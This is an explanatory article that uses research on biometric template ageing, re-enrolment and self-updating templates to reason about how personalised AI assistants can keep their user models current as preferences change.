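# Staying aligned to a user whose preferences drift, with lessons from biometric template aging

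## A stored model of a person who keeps changing

A personalised AI assistant works from a stored model of its user's tastes, circumstances and preferred style of answer. Biometric systems also work from stored models of people. The US National Academies define biometrics as the automated recognition of individuals from their behavioural and biological characteristics, so the record may describe a face, a fingerprint or a typing rhythm. Both kinds of system rely on a record made earlier, while the person keeps changing. Biometric engineers have names for the resulting errors and several tested remedies. Designers of AI assistants face the same problem, but their records are much harder to check.

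*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models keep up with changing users, includes an invented restaurant owner in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells her assistant that she wants someone to listen, and she asks for more stories and imagery. Then there is a fire at the restaurant, the community rebuilds it, and a national heritage award follows. By November, she wants a step-by-step plan when she needs support. On the eve of a radio debate about the rezoning of her block, she asks for a "confidence jolt". An assistant that still relies on the September record describes a lone advocate walking past shuttered shops at dawn, whereas a reply that fits her current preference gives her three lines to write on a card and rehearse twice.

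Face ID, the face-recognition lock on iPhones, adapts on its own to make-up or growing facial hair. After a larger change, such as shaving off a full beard, the phone requires the passcode before it updates its face data, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. The user can see that recognition failed and can correct it by entering the code. The restaurant owner, by contrast, gets a warm, well-written reply in a style she has outgrown, and nothing in the exchange marks it as a mistake.

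### How a biometric system recognises someone

The cycle begins with enrolment, when the owner of a new phone presses a finger on the sensor several times or shows her face from many angles. In a step called feature extraction, software turns these samples into a mathematical description called a template. Apple's *Biometric security* describes how Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots to form a depth map, adds a flat infrared image, and transforms both into a mathematical representation. Templates are selective from the start. Apple's fingerprint reader, for example, deliberately discards the fine detail needed to reconstruct the print.

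At each later attempt, the system extracts features from a fresh sample and compares them with the template to produce a similarity score. If the score is above a set threshold, the phone unlocks. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, by Greg Fiumara, who leads fingerprint evaluations at the US standards agency, explains the whole sequence.

Some systems also update the stored template. According to Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, Face ID may add the new representation to its stored one after a successful unlock, to keep pace with natural changes in the face. It also updates when a sample comes close to matching and the owner then enters the passcode. Apple's iris scanner, Optic ID, updates after every successful authentication. Updating a template from samples the system itself has accepted is called self-update. The supervised alternative is re-enrolment, in which the person makes a new template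 under the same conditions as the first. *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) points out that this takes time and requires operators.

A biometric system that doesn't update its stored templates usually becomes less accurate. The review *Adaptive Biometric Systems* attributes this loss to changing conditions and to the ageing of the biometric data. Template ageing is the increase in recognition errors as time passes after enrolment.

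### Two kinds of error

A false match accepts an impostor, and a false non-match rejects the rightful person. Raising the score threshold for a match makes false matches less likely but false non-matches more likely. In a made-up example with twenty attempts on one phone, strangers make ten and score 12, 18, 25, 31, 36, 40, 47, 52, 55 and 62. The owner makes the other ten and scores 45, 58, 66, 71, 77, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 95. Suppose that a year later, with the same template, each of the owner's scores has dropped by ten points and the strangers' scores are unchanged.

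| Threshold | False matches | False non-matches at enrolment | False non-matches a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 57 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

At a threshold of 57, both error rates are 10 per cent. This shared value is the equal error rate, or EER, and researchers use it to compare systems by a single number. A year later, the rates are equal at a threshold of 53, and the EER has doubled to 20 per cent.

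Few products run at the threshold where the two rates meet. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 attempts and one false non-match in 100,000 might be a good trade-off. The EER can also barely move while the two rates change in opposite directions. Giot and colleagues studied people typing the same password over several sessions and found that, with no updating, false non-matches fell because the rightful users grew practised at typing it. False matches rose, which the researchers attributed to impostors also improving. They therefore recommend reporting both rates. The same advice holds for assistants, because a system might follow real changes faster merely by following everything faster.

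A stored record that accepts more variation in a person is also more likely to match a stranger. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device at less than 1 in 1 million with one enrolled face, and at up to 1 in 500,000 with two enrolled appearances. For fingerprints, the chance rises from 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger to as much as 1 in 10,000 with five.

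### The corresponding cycle in an assistant

An assistant gathers evidence from conversation, forms or revises a user model (whatever the system stores or infers about a person's preferences), and uses that model to write a response. The user's reaction is new evidence, and the cycle repeats. Evidence can also come from outside the current chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail.

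Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give the ideal form of this revision as a formula. For a finite list of possible preference states it comes down to two steps. Let *s* be a state the user may be in now, *r* a state she may have been in before, and *e* the latest evidence; the sign ∝ means "in proportion to":

$$\text{forecast}(s) = \sum_{r} P(s \mid r) \times \text{old belief}(r)$$

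$$\text{new belief}(s) \propto P(e \mid s) \times \text{forecast}(s)$$

The first line updates the old belief to allow for all the ways the person may have changed since. The second weighs each possible state by how well it would explain the latest evidence. Nobody can compute this exactly over months of ordinary language. Lu and colleagues use it to guide their design, in which a trained language model reads the history and writes short text records. The formula assumes that the user's next state depends only on her last one, which leaves out any effect of the assistant's own replies. That assumption would be reasonable for a camera, but it is doubtful for something people talk to every day.

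In practice, updating means deciding what to do with existing records. *AlpsBench* (2026), a test built on real dialogues, sorts these decisions into retention, addition and modification. Plain overwriting loses information because it would remove the same entry whether a user has come to dislike spicy food or has asked the assistant to stop bringing it up. Lu and colleagues therefore give every record four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, the situations to which it applies, and a status of active, superseded or retracted. *TransMem* (2026) describes a system that stores the change itself, with the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date the new one takes effect. The system looks for a change only after several candidate messages have accumulated. This wait serves part of the purpose of a biometric threshold by reducing false alarms from a single odd remark.

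### What form the user model takes

The simplest user model is a written profile. In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, described how ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserted it at the start of each new one. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how, in the 2026 version, a background process reviews many conversations and updates the summary over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the trip took place. OpenAI concedes that the older list of saved memories tended to become outdated.

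Alternatively, a system can leave past conversations as they are and search them when a request comes in. Willison found that Anthropic's Claude did this through search calls that the user could see. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness of retrieval to its reliance on similarity of meaning. A question about commuting brings up an old remark about cycling to work, but may miss a later remark that mentions an injury but not a bicycle.

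The other forms come from training. A personalised reward model scores each candidate reply on how well it suits this user, and developers use the scores to train or steer the assistant. Developers can also adjust the language model's weights, its numerical parameters, on one person's data. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that this kind of training needs a lot of data from each user, costs more than prompting or retrieval, and can fit too closely to one person's patterns.

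A user whose preferences drift can read a stored profile and delete an outdated line, though the old information may survive elsewhere. OpenAI notes, for example, that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. A reward model fitted to last year's ratings continues to rank replies by her old preferences, but she sees only the replies and has no outdated line to find and delete.

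### Four causes of an apparent change

An assistant observes behaviour, and a change in behaviour can have at least four causes.

Noise or mood is the most ordinary reason a user's behavior can misrepresent their lasting preferences. According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and the chatbot has since kept a record that the reporter doesn't like them. The request could reflect a lasting dislike, but the reporter may just have eaten lentils all week. Sometimes the evidence comes from another person. Every's *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory* describes how Spotify recommends children's film music to its writer because his six-year-old daughter shares the account. Biometric systems have noise as well. An airport kiosk kept rejecting Fiumara's face because light was reflecting off his shaved head,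 and a kiosk in a better-shaded corner let him through.

A new situation can change what an assistant should suggest to a person without changing her tastes. Chao and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work and asks for gear, then months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning this week's commute should leave out the bicycle but keep the record that the user likes cycling, because the leg will heal.

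A new belief can change a person's preference without changing the goal behind it. Suppose a runner who wants healthy knees asks for thin-soled shoes, then reads that they cause injuries and asks for cushioned ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, whether someone prefers wood to bricks likewise depends on her goal, which might be to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. If what the runner read is wrong, correcting it would bring back her old preference, but an assistant that recorded only the switch would never offer the correction.

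The remaining case is a change in what the person values. *TransMem* describes a user who liked quick solo workouts, joins a hiking group, and comes to prefer longer outings in company. This could be a new taste, or an old taste for company that has become easy to satisfy. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists learn more by treating tastes as stable and looking for changes in prices, incomes or acquired skill to explain changes in behaviour. On their account, a person who listens to more and more good music need not have come to value it more. Practice builds up "consumption capital", which makes each hour of listening yield more enjoyment and so lowers the effective price of that enjoyment.

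They offer this as a productive assumption that nobody can prove directly, and an assistant does not have to accept it. But it shows how little behaviour alone can establish. The hiker should get hiking suggestions on either reading. The two readings lead to different suggestions when the group dissolves, or when the assistant has to guess what she would like in another part of her life.

### Where the two fields correspond

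| Biometric system | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | First instructions and early conversations |
| Sample | Message, choice, correction or rating |
| Template | User model |
| Threshold | Evidence required before the model changes |
| False match | Recording a mood, or another person's taste, as the user's own |
| False non-match | Treating a real change as noise |
| Template ageing | A user model that goes stale |
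| Re-enrolment | Asking the user again |
| Self-update | Revising the model automatically from conversation |
| Passcode | No full equivalent; the user's own word comes nearest |

The analogy with biometrics is weak in three places. First, someone can check a person's identity, but ordinary conversation, as Li and colleagues stress, never reveals a user's true preferences, and the same history can fit several accounts of how those preferences changed. Second, an assistant can influence the preferences it records, whereas a scanner does not alter the face it scans. Third, a manipulated user is still the same person, with the same claim to have the assistant act on her behalf, whereas an impostor is someone else.

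## Fixed templates and scheduled re-enrolment

The simplest policy is to enrol a person once and leave the template alone, accepting that false non-matches will rise as the person changes. Its one clear security advantage is that an impostor who gets in once does not alter the template, so the next attempt is no easier. How long a fixed template stays usable depends on the trait. Errors grow within weeks for typing, while a good face photograph can remain usable for most of a decade.

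### Measuring ageing

Any difference between two captures can lower a score, including a change in the lighting, the camera or the way the person stands. As quoted by Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov in the NIST report *IREX VI*, the ISO testing standard counts time-related changes in the person's presentation and in the sensor as template ageing, along with changes in the biometric pattern itself.

Comparing young people with old people doesn't measure ageing. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, report an EER of 4.7 per cent for faces aged 18 to 30 and 3.3 per cent for faces over 50. Younger faces were harder for that system, but the figures contain nothing about how one person's template wears out. A longitudinal study follows the same people, compares each later sample with their first one, and lets the gap grow. Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, in *Face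 Recognition Performance Under Aging*, fit a line for every person:

$$Y_{ij} = \pi_{0i} + \pi_{1i}\,\Delta T_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *Y* is the score of person *i*'s *j*-th later image and Δ*T* is the number of years since enrolment. Each person has a starting level π₀ and a yearly change π₁, and ε is the difference between the actual score and the line. The researchers then add terms for image quality, so that they don't count a low score caused by a blurred photograph as an effect of aging.

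Two samples per person would be too few. In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) photographed volunteers in the same German studio, under standard lighting, for more than two and a half years. Scores varied more from day to day than over the whole period.

### Faces

Deb and colleagues studied police mugshots of repeat offenders, using 147,784 images of 18,007 people from Pinellas County, Florida, and 82,450 images of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police. Each person's images spanned at least five years. The team set the threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between different people would produce a false match. From lines fitted to the data, and assuming photographs of average quality, they estimate that 99 per cent of people would still match their first image after 10.5 years with one commercial matcher and 8.5 years with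 another. Individuals varied a great deal around the average.

An older version of the better matcher had lasted only 6.5 years on the Florida images. The newer version's scores fell slightly faster, by 0.143 standard deviations a year against 0.136. It lasted longer because it separated genuine pairs from strangers more widely at the start, so its scores had further to fall before they reached the threshold. Allowing for poor photographs raised the estimate for the weaker matcher from 5.5 years to 8.5.

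Scores declined more slowly in the German study, which had better conditions. On one commercial matcher's scale from 0 to 1, the average score was down by 0.009 in the first year and by 0.016 in the third. No genuine comparison fell below 0.755, the threshold the researchers considered realistic. Scores from open-source matchers declined faster. Schulz and colleagues say the decline fits the European Union's renewal periods for identity cards, but they base this on a straight line extended well beyond their data, which cover less than three years.

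Ganmati and colleagues measured ageing in more compact templates of 64 or 128 bits, small enough for a smart card. They took 566 people photographed at three or more ages and counted the bits that differed between each pair of images. The median drift per decade was 1.357 bits for the short code and 2.571 for the long one. They conclude that shorter codes are more stable at a fixed threshold. But the median drift was about 2 per cent of the code's length per decade in both cases, and the longer code had the lower EER in every age group. The photographs were also taken in uncontrolled settings, so some of the drift may come from the cameras.

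Fingerprints remain reliable over time at least as well. Deb and colleagues cite a study by Yoon and Jain of 15,597 people, in which genuine scores fell but recognition accuracy stayed stable for up to 12 years.

### The dispute over irises

*Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse* (Baker, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011) reports that iris matchers failed to match two images of the same iris more often when the images were taken years apart. Iris researchers had long assumed that one enrolment would last a lifetime. The study, at the University of Notre Dame, used 6,797 images of 46 irises from 23 people, taken over about four years with one camera in one studio. It compared pairs of images taken no more than 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart. At a fixed threshold, false non-matches were about 50 per cent more frequent over the long gap, so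 a rate of 2 per cent, say, would become 3 per cent. The rate rose with all three matchers tested, but scores for pairs of images from different people didn't shift.

NIST reached a very different result with far more people. Tabassi and colleagues analysed logs of 7,876 travellers who had each used a Canadian border programme's iris cameras at least forty times over four to nine years. They scored matches by Hamming distance, roughly the share of bits that differ between two iris codes, so a higher number means a worse match. The average distance grew at a rate of 0.003 per decade. A single traveller's distance ordinarily varied by about 0.04 from one use to the next, and changing cameras added 0.05. They found no widespread ageing, though a small percentage of travellers got steadily worse scores.

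Researchers disagree partly about what "iris ageing" means. NIST's report restricts the term to irreversible changes in the healthy iris or the anatomy next to it. Bowyer and Ortiz (2015), in *Critical examination of the IREX VI results*, object that the ISO standard's definition is broader. The difference matters most for pupil size. When a pupil is narrower than it was at enrolment, the visible pattern of the iris stretches and the match gets worse. Tabassi and colleagues re-examined Notre Dame's images and found that pupils in a later collection, from 2008 to 2010, had narrowed by the final year. Once they subtracted an amount proportional to the change in pupil size, most of the apparent ageing disappeared. Baker and colleagues had ruled out pupil size in their own images because it correlated only weakly with the change in scores.

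The two sides also disagree about the border data. Ortiz (2015) points out that the logged distances stop abruptly at the high end. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging*, the data set omitted every value above a threshold, which biases the estimate downwards. The missing values are the failed matches, where ageing would show up first. Requiring forty uses may have had a similar effect, since travellers whose irises stopped matching would have had little reason to keep using the camera. In NIST's reply, a paper also titled *IREX VI*, Grother, Matey and Quinn rejected all seven criticisms, some as irrelevant or mistaken and others as correct but too small to matter. In slides for NIST's International Biometric Performance Conference, Bowyer argued that the report's design could reveal ageing but could never rule it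 out.

Both findings can be true. Irreversible change in the iris is probably slow for most healthy adults, but errors can still rise over a few years for other reasons, such as a change in lighting. Either cause can lock someone out of a building, but the remedy differs. A new template helps if the iris has changed, but one made because the lighting changed may fail as soon as the lighting changes back.

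Later work on children supports the same conclusion. Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers (2025), in *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, followed 276 children enrolled between ages 4 and 12, some for more than eight years. With thresholds adjusted for children, average false non-match rates were 0.20 per cent for one matcher and 0.33 per cent for another. All the failures came from 26 children, mostly in blurred or obstructed images, and the same children often matched again at later sessions. The researchers attribute one matcher's decline to the children's development and the other's to true template ageing. These effects are hard to separate because a child's age and the time since enrolment increase together.

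### Typing

Typing rhythm is a habit, and it drifts much faster. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type 40 set passwords, four times each, in weekly sessions over eight weeks. They tested four matchers on people whose typing was not used in training, and recorded the EER at each gap between enrolment and test.

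| Matcher | Same week | 1 week | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer network | 14.6% | 18.4% | 21.4% | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| Decision-tree classifier | 17.2% | 20.6% | 23.5% | 25.2% | 27.0% |
| Simple distance measure | 21.0% | 24.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| Recurrent network | 27.2% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 34.0% | 37.1% |

Each extra week added about 1.7 percentage points of error across all four matchers. Their ranking never changed, so Parkinson and colleagues advise choosing a matcher for its same-day accuracy and handling ageing through the re-enrolment schedule.

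These error rates are far too high for a working product. With the threshold set to let in 1 per cent of impostors, the matchers rejected 80 to 95 per cent of genuine attempts. The researchers reset the threshold at every gap, whereas a deployed system would usually keep its original one. Their figures measure how hard it becomes to tell people apart, so a real system's false acceptance and false rejection rates could change differently. The participants all came from one institution, but the increase from the first week to the last appeared in every test group and with every matcher.

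### Renewing on a schedule

Scheduled re-enrolment replaces the template at set times, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Identity documents do this by expiring. Passports commonly last 5 or 10 years, and each renewal includes a new photograph. Membership in Canada's NEXUS programme for trusted travellers, which takes iris images, comes up for renewal every five years. India's national identity programme, Aadhaar, requires children to enrol again at ages 5 and 15, a schedule based more on growth than on fixed intervals.

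Venkataswamy and colleagues argue that Aadhaar and NEXUS set these periods for children without long-term evidence. They suggest that a good iris image taken at age 7 or later might serve for 10 to 12 years, although their data cover only eight and a half. In the mugshot results, a sensible period depends heavily on the matcher. Deb and colleagues estimate 10.5 years for one matcher and 8.5 for the other, so a ten-year passport would fit within only the first estimate. If the border agency tolerated one false match in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, both estimates would exceed ten years.

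Re-enrolment also gives somebody a chance to check who is enrolling. Tabassi and colleagues recommend re-enrolling only in front of a trained operator, who should look for contact lenses, artificial fingerprints and masks. They advise against automatic replacement unless the system's owner has thought through the security risks. For systems that search for people under false identities, they recommend also keeping the old samples, with their dates, because the newest image may be a bad one.

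### How often to renew

Renewing too often wastes effort, and renewing too rarely lets errors build up. A short calculation finds the balance. Suppose that error grows by *r* percentage points a week after each enrolment, and that people re-enrol every *T* weeks. The extra error climbs from zero to *rT*, so its average over the interval is *rT*/2. Let *c* be the cost of one re-enrolment, in "point-weeks": a cost of 10 means that re-enrolling is as unwelcome as one extra point of error for ten weeks. Spread over the interval, that comes to *c*/*T* a week. The total to minimise is

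$$L(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rT}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{r}{2} = 0, \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}$$

If the growth rate is 1.7 points a week, as in the typing study, and the burden of each re-enrolment is 10 point-weeks, the best interval between re-enrolments is about 3.4 weeks. The burden figure is only illustrative.

| Interval | Re-enrolment cost per week | Average extra error | Total |
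|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10.0 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 weeks | 5.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 3.4 weeks | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 8 weeks | 1.3 | 6.8 | 8.1 |

Because of the square root, the best interval is fairly insensitive to changes in re-enrolment cost and ageing rate. If re-enrolment cost four times as much, the best interval would only double. If re-enrolment cost the same but the trait aged a hundred times more slowly, it would need renewal a tenth as often.

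The formula assumes that error grows linearly, but in the typing data it grew faster at first. The Transformer's EER rose by 3.8 points in the first week and then by about 1.2 points a week. Some of that first rise is probably ordinary variation between typing sessions, which a new template would not remove for long. Counting only the growth after the first week gives best re-enrolment intervals of about 3.7 to 4.3 weeks for the four matchers.

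Error growth is less linear for faces. A person's match scores can fall for years without causing a rejection and then start to drop below the threshold, so an average rate of error growth would be a poor guide to when to re-enrol. It makes more sense to estimate how long nearly everyone's scores will stay above the threshold and re-enrol people within that time, much as a passport office does.

### Different intervals for different preferences

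For an assistant, re-enrolment means asking the user again. The biometric results give no reason to ask about everything on the same schedule. A preferred writing style might change within a season, a diet over years, and moral commitments only over decades, though how fast people actually change is an empirical question. A yearly review could be too late to catch a change in writing style, yet needlessly repeat questions about moral commitments, such as whether the user still objects to eating animals. If the assistant never asks, it risks holding the user to views she has abandoned.

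The formula also gives every error the same weight, which is reasonable for a lock. But an assistant that gets the tone of an email wrong does little harm, while a wrong record of a food allergy could be dangerous. If each error does *w* times as much harm, the second term becomes *wrT*/2 and the best interval becomes √(2*c*/*wr*). A preference whose errors are 25 times as harmful therefore needs checking five times as often, even if it changes no faster.

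A few questions spread over several weeks would be safer than one long questionnaire, which may catch the user in an unusual mood. The assistant would then work from that mood until the next review. In the typing study, the simple distance measure had an average EER of 33.3 per cent when its template came from one session and 27.4 per cent when it came from five. The decision-tree classifier gained nothing from the extra sessions, so more samples don't always help.

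Scheduled re-enrolment misses sudden changes between renewals. If a change is equally likely at any point in the interval, the old record stays in use for half an interval on average, and for almost a whole one at worst. In the fifth week of the typing study, a Covid lockdown moved participants from university computers to their own, and error rose by about half a point on top of the effect of time. NIST left injury and disease out of its definition of iris ageing partly because they can alter an eye arbitrarily fast. Preferences can also change quickly. Within two months, the restaurant owner in *HorizonBench* went from wanting a listener to wanting a step-by-step plan. Reviewing a user's diet each January may suit tastes that shift over years, but if she learns in February that she has coeliac disease, the assistant will keep giving her recipes with wheat for eleven months if it waits for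 the next review.

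## Templates that update themselves

A system that updates its own template doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled review. Every successful unlock supplies a fresh sample, with no operator and no extra effort. But nobody has checked that the sample came from the owner. The system relies only on its match score, which it computes from the same template it is about to change.

### The update loop

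Orrù (2021), in *Template update algorithms and their application to face recognition systems*, sets out the standard procedure. It starts from a gallery, the set of samples that the system stores for one person. The template may be the gallery itself or an average computed from it. With an acceptance check included, the loop has five steps:

1. Compare the new sample with the template.
2. Let the person in if the match passes the acceptance threshold.
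3. Test the accepted sample against a second, stricter threshold, the update threshold.
4. Add the sample to the gallery if it passes this test as well.
5. Recompute the template and the update threshold from the new gallery, and wait for the next sample.

Some systems run the last three steps after every attempt, and others collect a batch of samples first. *Template Update Methods in Adaptive Biometric Systems*, a review by Rattani, Freni and colleagues (2009), cites a comparison that found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

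The update threshold is stricter than the acceptance threshold because its mistakes last longer. Accepting a stranger is one break-in, but adding the stranger's sample to the gallery affects every later comparison. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) examines the most cautious setting, an update threshold that no impostor in the test data can pass. In the earlier made-up example of twenty attempts on a phone, an acceptance threshold of 57 lets in one stranger, who scored 62. An update threshold of 63 keeps every stranger out of the gallery and still admits eight of the owner's ten samples. But the example has only ten strangers, and the same threshold may admit some in a larger group.

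### Growing and sliding windows

A gallery can change in two simple ways. With a growing window, the system adds new samples and never removes any. With a sliding window, it drops the oldest sample each time it adds a new one, so the gallery stays the same size.

A simplified example shows the difference. The trait is a single number that starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 a week. Each week the system takes one sample and accepts it if it is within 1 of the template, which is the average of the gallery. The system adds every accepted sample to the gallery.

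In week *t*, a growing gallery holds the samples from week 0 to week *t* − 1, and their average is 0.05(*t* − 1). The trait has reached 0.1*t*, so the gap between trait and template is

$$0.1t - 0.05(t-1) = 0.05(t+1)$$

The template lags by about half of the total drift. The average of a five-sample sliding window equals its middle sample, which is three weeks old, so the gap stays at 0.3 once the window is full.

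| Week | Trait | Gap, fixed template | Gap, growing window | Gap, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.50, rejected | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.00, rejected | 1.05, rejected | 0.30 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 3.00, rejected | 2.05, rejected | 0.30 |

The fixed template fails in week 11 and the growing window in week 20. The growing window never recovers because the system adds only the samples it accepts, so its template stays at 0.95 while the trait moves further away.

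Suppose that in week 10 the trait suddenly jumps by an extra 1.5. The gap becomes 2.05 for the growing window and 1.8 for the sliding one. The system rejects the sample in both cases and adds nothing, so the template stays the same. The owner remains locked out, however often she tries, until somebody enrols her again.

A shorter sliding window adapts faster, since a window of *n* weekly samples lags by (*n* + 1)/2 weeks, but it also gives each sample more weight. An impostor's sample makes up a fifth of a five-sample template until five more updates remove it. In a growing gallery that already held twenty samples, the same sample would make up only a twenty-first, but it would stay permanently.

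The stricter update threshold has a drawback too. If the system adds only samples within 0.5 of the template, the growing window stops updating in week 10 and locks the owner out in week 15 instead of week 20. The sliding window is unaffected because its gap never exceeds 0.3. With an update distance of 0.2, however, the sliding window also stops updating and fails in week 12, only one week later than a template that never changed.

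### Learning only from familiar samples

A self-updating system can learn only from samples that already resemble its template, which Rattani and colleagues identify as the method's main weakness. The system therefore leaves out the unusual samples, which would improve the template most. Relaxing the match threshold admits some of them but also raises the chance of adding an impostor's sample.

Giot and colleagues describe earlier work that represented samples as points in a network and linked the similar ones. One person's samples could form several unconnected groups, and self-update that began in one group never reached the others. In *Analysis of unsupervised template update in biometric recognition systems*, Didaci, Marcialis and Roli (2014) similarly explain self-update as path-based clustering, which groups points connected by a chain of close neighbours. A template can change a lot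 through small steps along such a chain, but it can't cross a gap. The size of the largest single step therefore matters more than the total change. For example, a face passes through many intermediate stages as a beard grows over six weeks, but changes in one step when the beard is shaved off.

As updates build on one another, the gallery can also drift towards another user, even without an attack. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (Orrù, Marcialis and Roli, 2019) reports that the first samples a system adds look much like the originals, while later ones include odder expressions and lighting, which overlap with odd pictures of other people. Attackers exploit the same weakness.

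Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, tested this on 46 people who had photographed themselves daily and posted the results on YouTube. The series ran from less than a year to twelve years. Each gallery began with a person's first five images. The researchers divided the rest into nine chronological batches, updated the galleries on one batch and tested on the next. With the best of three face-recognition models, the average EER was 2.54 per cent with no updating and 2.70 per cent with plain self-update. That difference is well within the variation between batches, but plain self-update was also slightly worse with the other two models. The share of impostor images in the galleries rose as updating went on, which the researchers think probably caused the higher error. Their update threshold was also fairly lenient, set to let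 1 per cent of impostor comparisons pass.

Adding a selection step greatly reduced the equal error rate, to 0.62 per cent. After each batch, the system found the centre of a cluster of similar images for each person and kept only the five images nearest to it. Experiments by Orrù and colleagues in 2019 suggest why this helped. Galleries of closely similar images stayed almost free of impostors, while galleries of images chosen to be as different as possible took in many. Those experiments shuffled the images into random batches, so they tested resistance to impostors more than resistance to ageing.

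Orrù and colleagues also conclude in their 2020 study that selection works better than updating by a human supervisor. This conclusion is much less convincing, because they simulated the supervisor by picking images at random. A real supervisor might choose badly, but would usually notice a photograph of the wrong person.

### Confirmation from a second trait

Co-update uses two traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, so that a new sample doesn't have to resemble its stored template. If the fingerprint matches with high confidence, the system adds the face captured at the same time, even when the face alone would have failed to match. Likewise, the system can add a difficult fingerprint when the face matches with high confidence.

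Suppose the owner's face has stayed at 0 on the line and then jumps to 1.5. The system uses a five-sample sliding window. After one confident fingerprint match, it replaces an old face sample with the new one, and the face template moves to 0.3. The gap is now 1.2, still too wide. A second confirmed sample narrows it to 0.9, and the face works on its own again. A growing gallery with twenty old samples would need ten confirmed new ones before the face worked on its own.

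*Capturing Large Intra-Class Variations of Biometric Data by Template Co-Updating* (Rattani, Marcialis and Roli, 2008) compared the two methods in controlled and uncontrolled conditions. Co-update did better when the enrolled templates represented the new samples poorly, and the two methods performed about equally when the templates represented them well. This fits the line example, where a second trait adds little as long as the first can follow by itself.

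Co-update assumes that the two traits don't fail together. If the fingerprint reader wrongly accepts a stranger with high confidence, the system adds the stranger's face to the owner's gallery, however little the two faces look alike. Plain self-update could not add a very different face in one step.

### Counting wrong updates

False matches and false non-matches describe who gets in. They don't show what happens to the template afterwards, so Giot and colleagues define two further error rates. The impostor update selection rate (IUSR) is the share of impostor samples that the system absorbs. The genuine update miss rate (GUMR) is the share of the owner's samples that it leaves out:

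$$\text{IUSR} = \frac{U_i}{N_i}, \qquad \text{GUMR} = \frac{N_g - U_g}{N_g}$$

Here *N* is the number of samples tested and *U* the number used in updating, with *i* for impostor and *g* for genuine. Suppose a system tests 30 impostor samples and 70 genuine ones, and uses 3 of the impostor samples and 49 of the genuine ones in updating. Its IUSR is 10 per cent and its GUMR is 30 per cent. A system that never updates has an IUSR of 0 and a GUMR of 100 per cent. The ideal GUMR is low but not zero, because some genuine samples are too noisy to be worth keeping.

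The researchers used these measures on a typing data set of 51 people, with 400 samples each over eight sessions. They enrolled each person with samples from the first session and used the other seven sessions to test and update the system. Impostor attempts, mixed in at random, made up 30 per cent of the total, and the researchers averaged the results of 100 runs.

They proposed keeping two references for each person and letting them develop in parallel. The system measures the distance from a new sample to both references, then makes one decision based on either the average of the two distances or the smaller one. If the sample qualifies for updating, each reference changes by its own rule. The team ranked nine arrangements on false matches, false non-matches, EER and the two update errors, then added up the ranks, so a lower total is better.

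| Pair of references | Total, distances averaged | Total, smaller distance |
|---|---|---|
| Growing and sliding | 17 | 18 |
| Never updated and sliding | 24 | 26 |
| Never updated and growing | 29 | 29 |

Running a growing and a sliding reference together beat using any one reference alone. Alone, a sliding reference scored 23, a growing one 26 and one that never changed 33. When the system averaged the pair's distances, the pair ranked fourth of nine arrangements on each of the two update errors. When the system used the smaller distance, the pair missed the fewest genuine samples but absorbed more impostor samples than all but one other arrangement.

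Rank totals are crude because they don't show how large the differences were. They also count some errors nearly twice, since the update decision uses the same score as the acceptance decision. The researchers distrusted the EER here because its threshold may not be compatible with the update threshold. When they left it out, the same two arrangements still ranked highest. They report similar conclusions from a second data set of 100 people.

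### Keeping an anchor

An anchor is an early, trusted template that stays unchanged beside the one that adapts. In the typing experiment, adding an anchor brought no gain. It raised the total from 23 to 24 or 26 for a sliding reference, and from 26 to 29 for a growing one. The growing reference with an anchor under the smaller-distance rule absorbed the most impostor samples. Giot and colleagues explain that the initial reference soon stopped representing the user, while the growing one could accumulate impostor samples.

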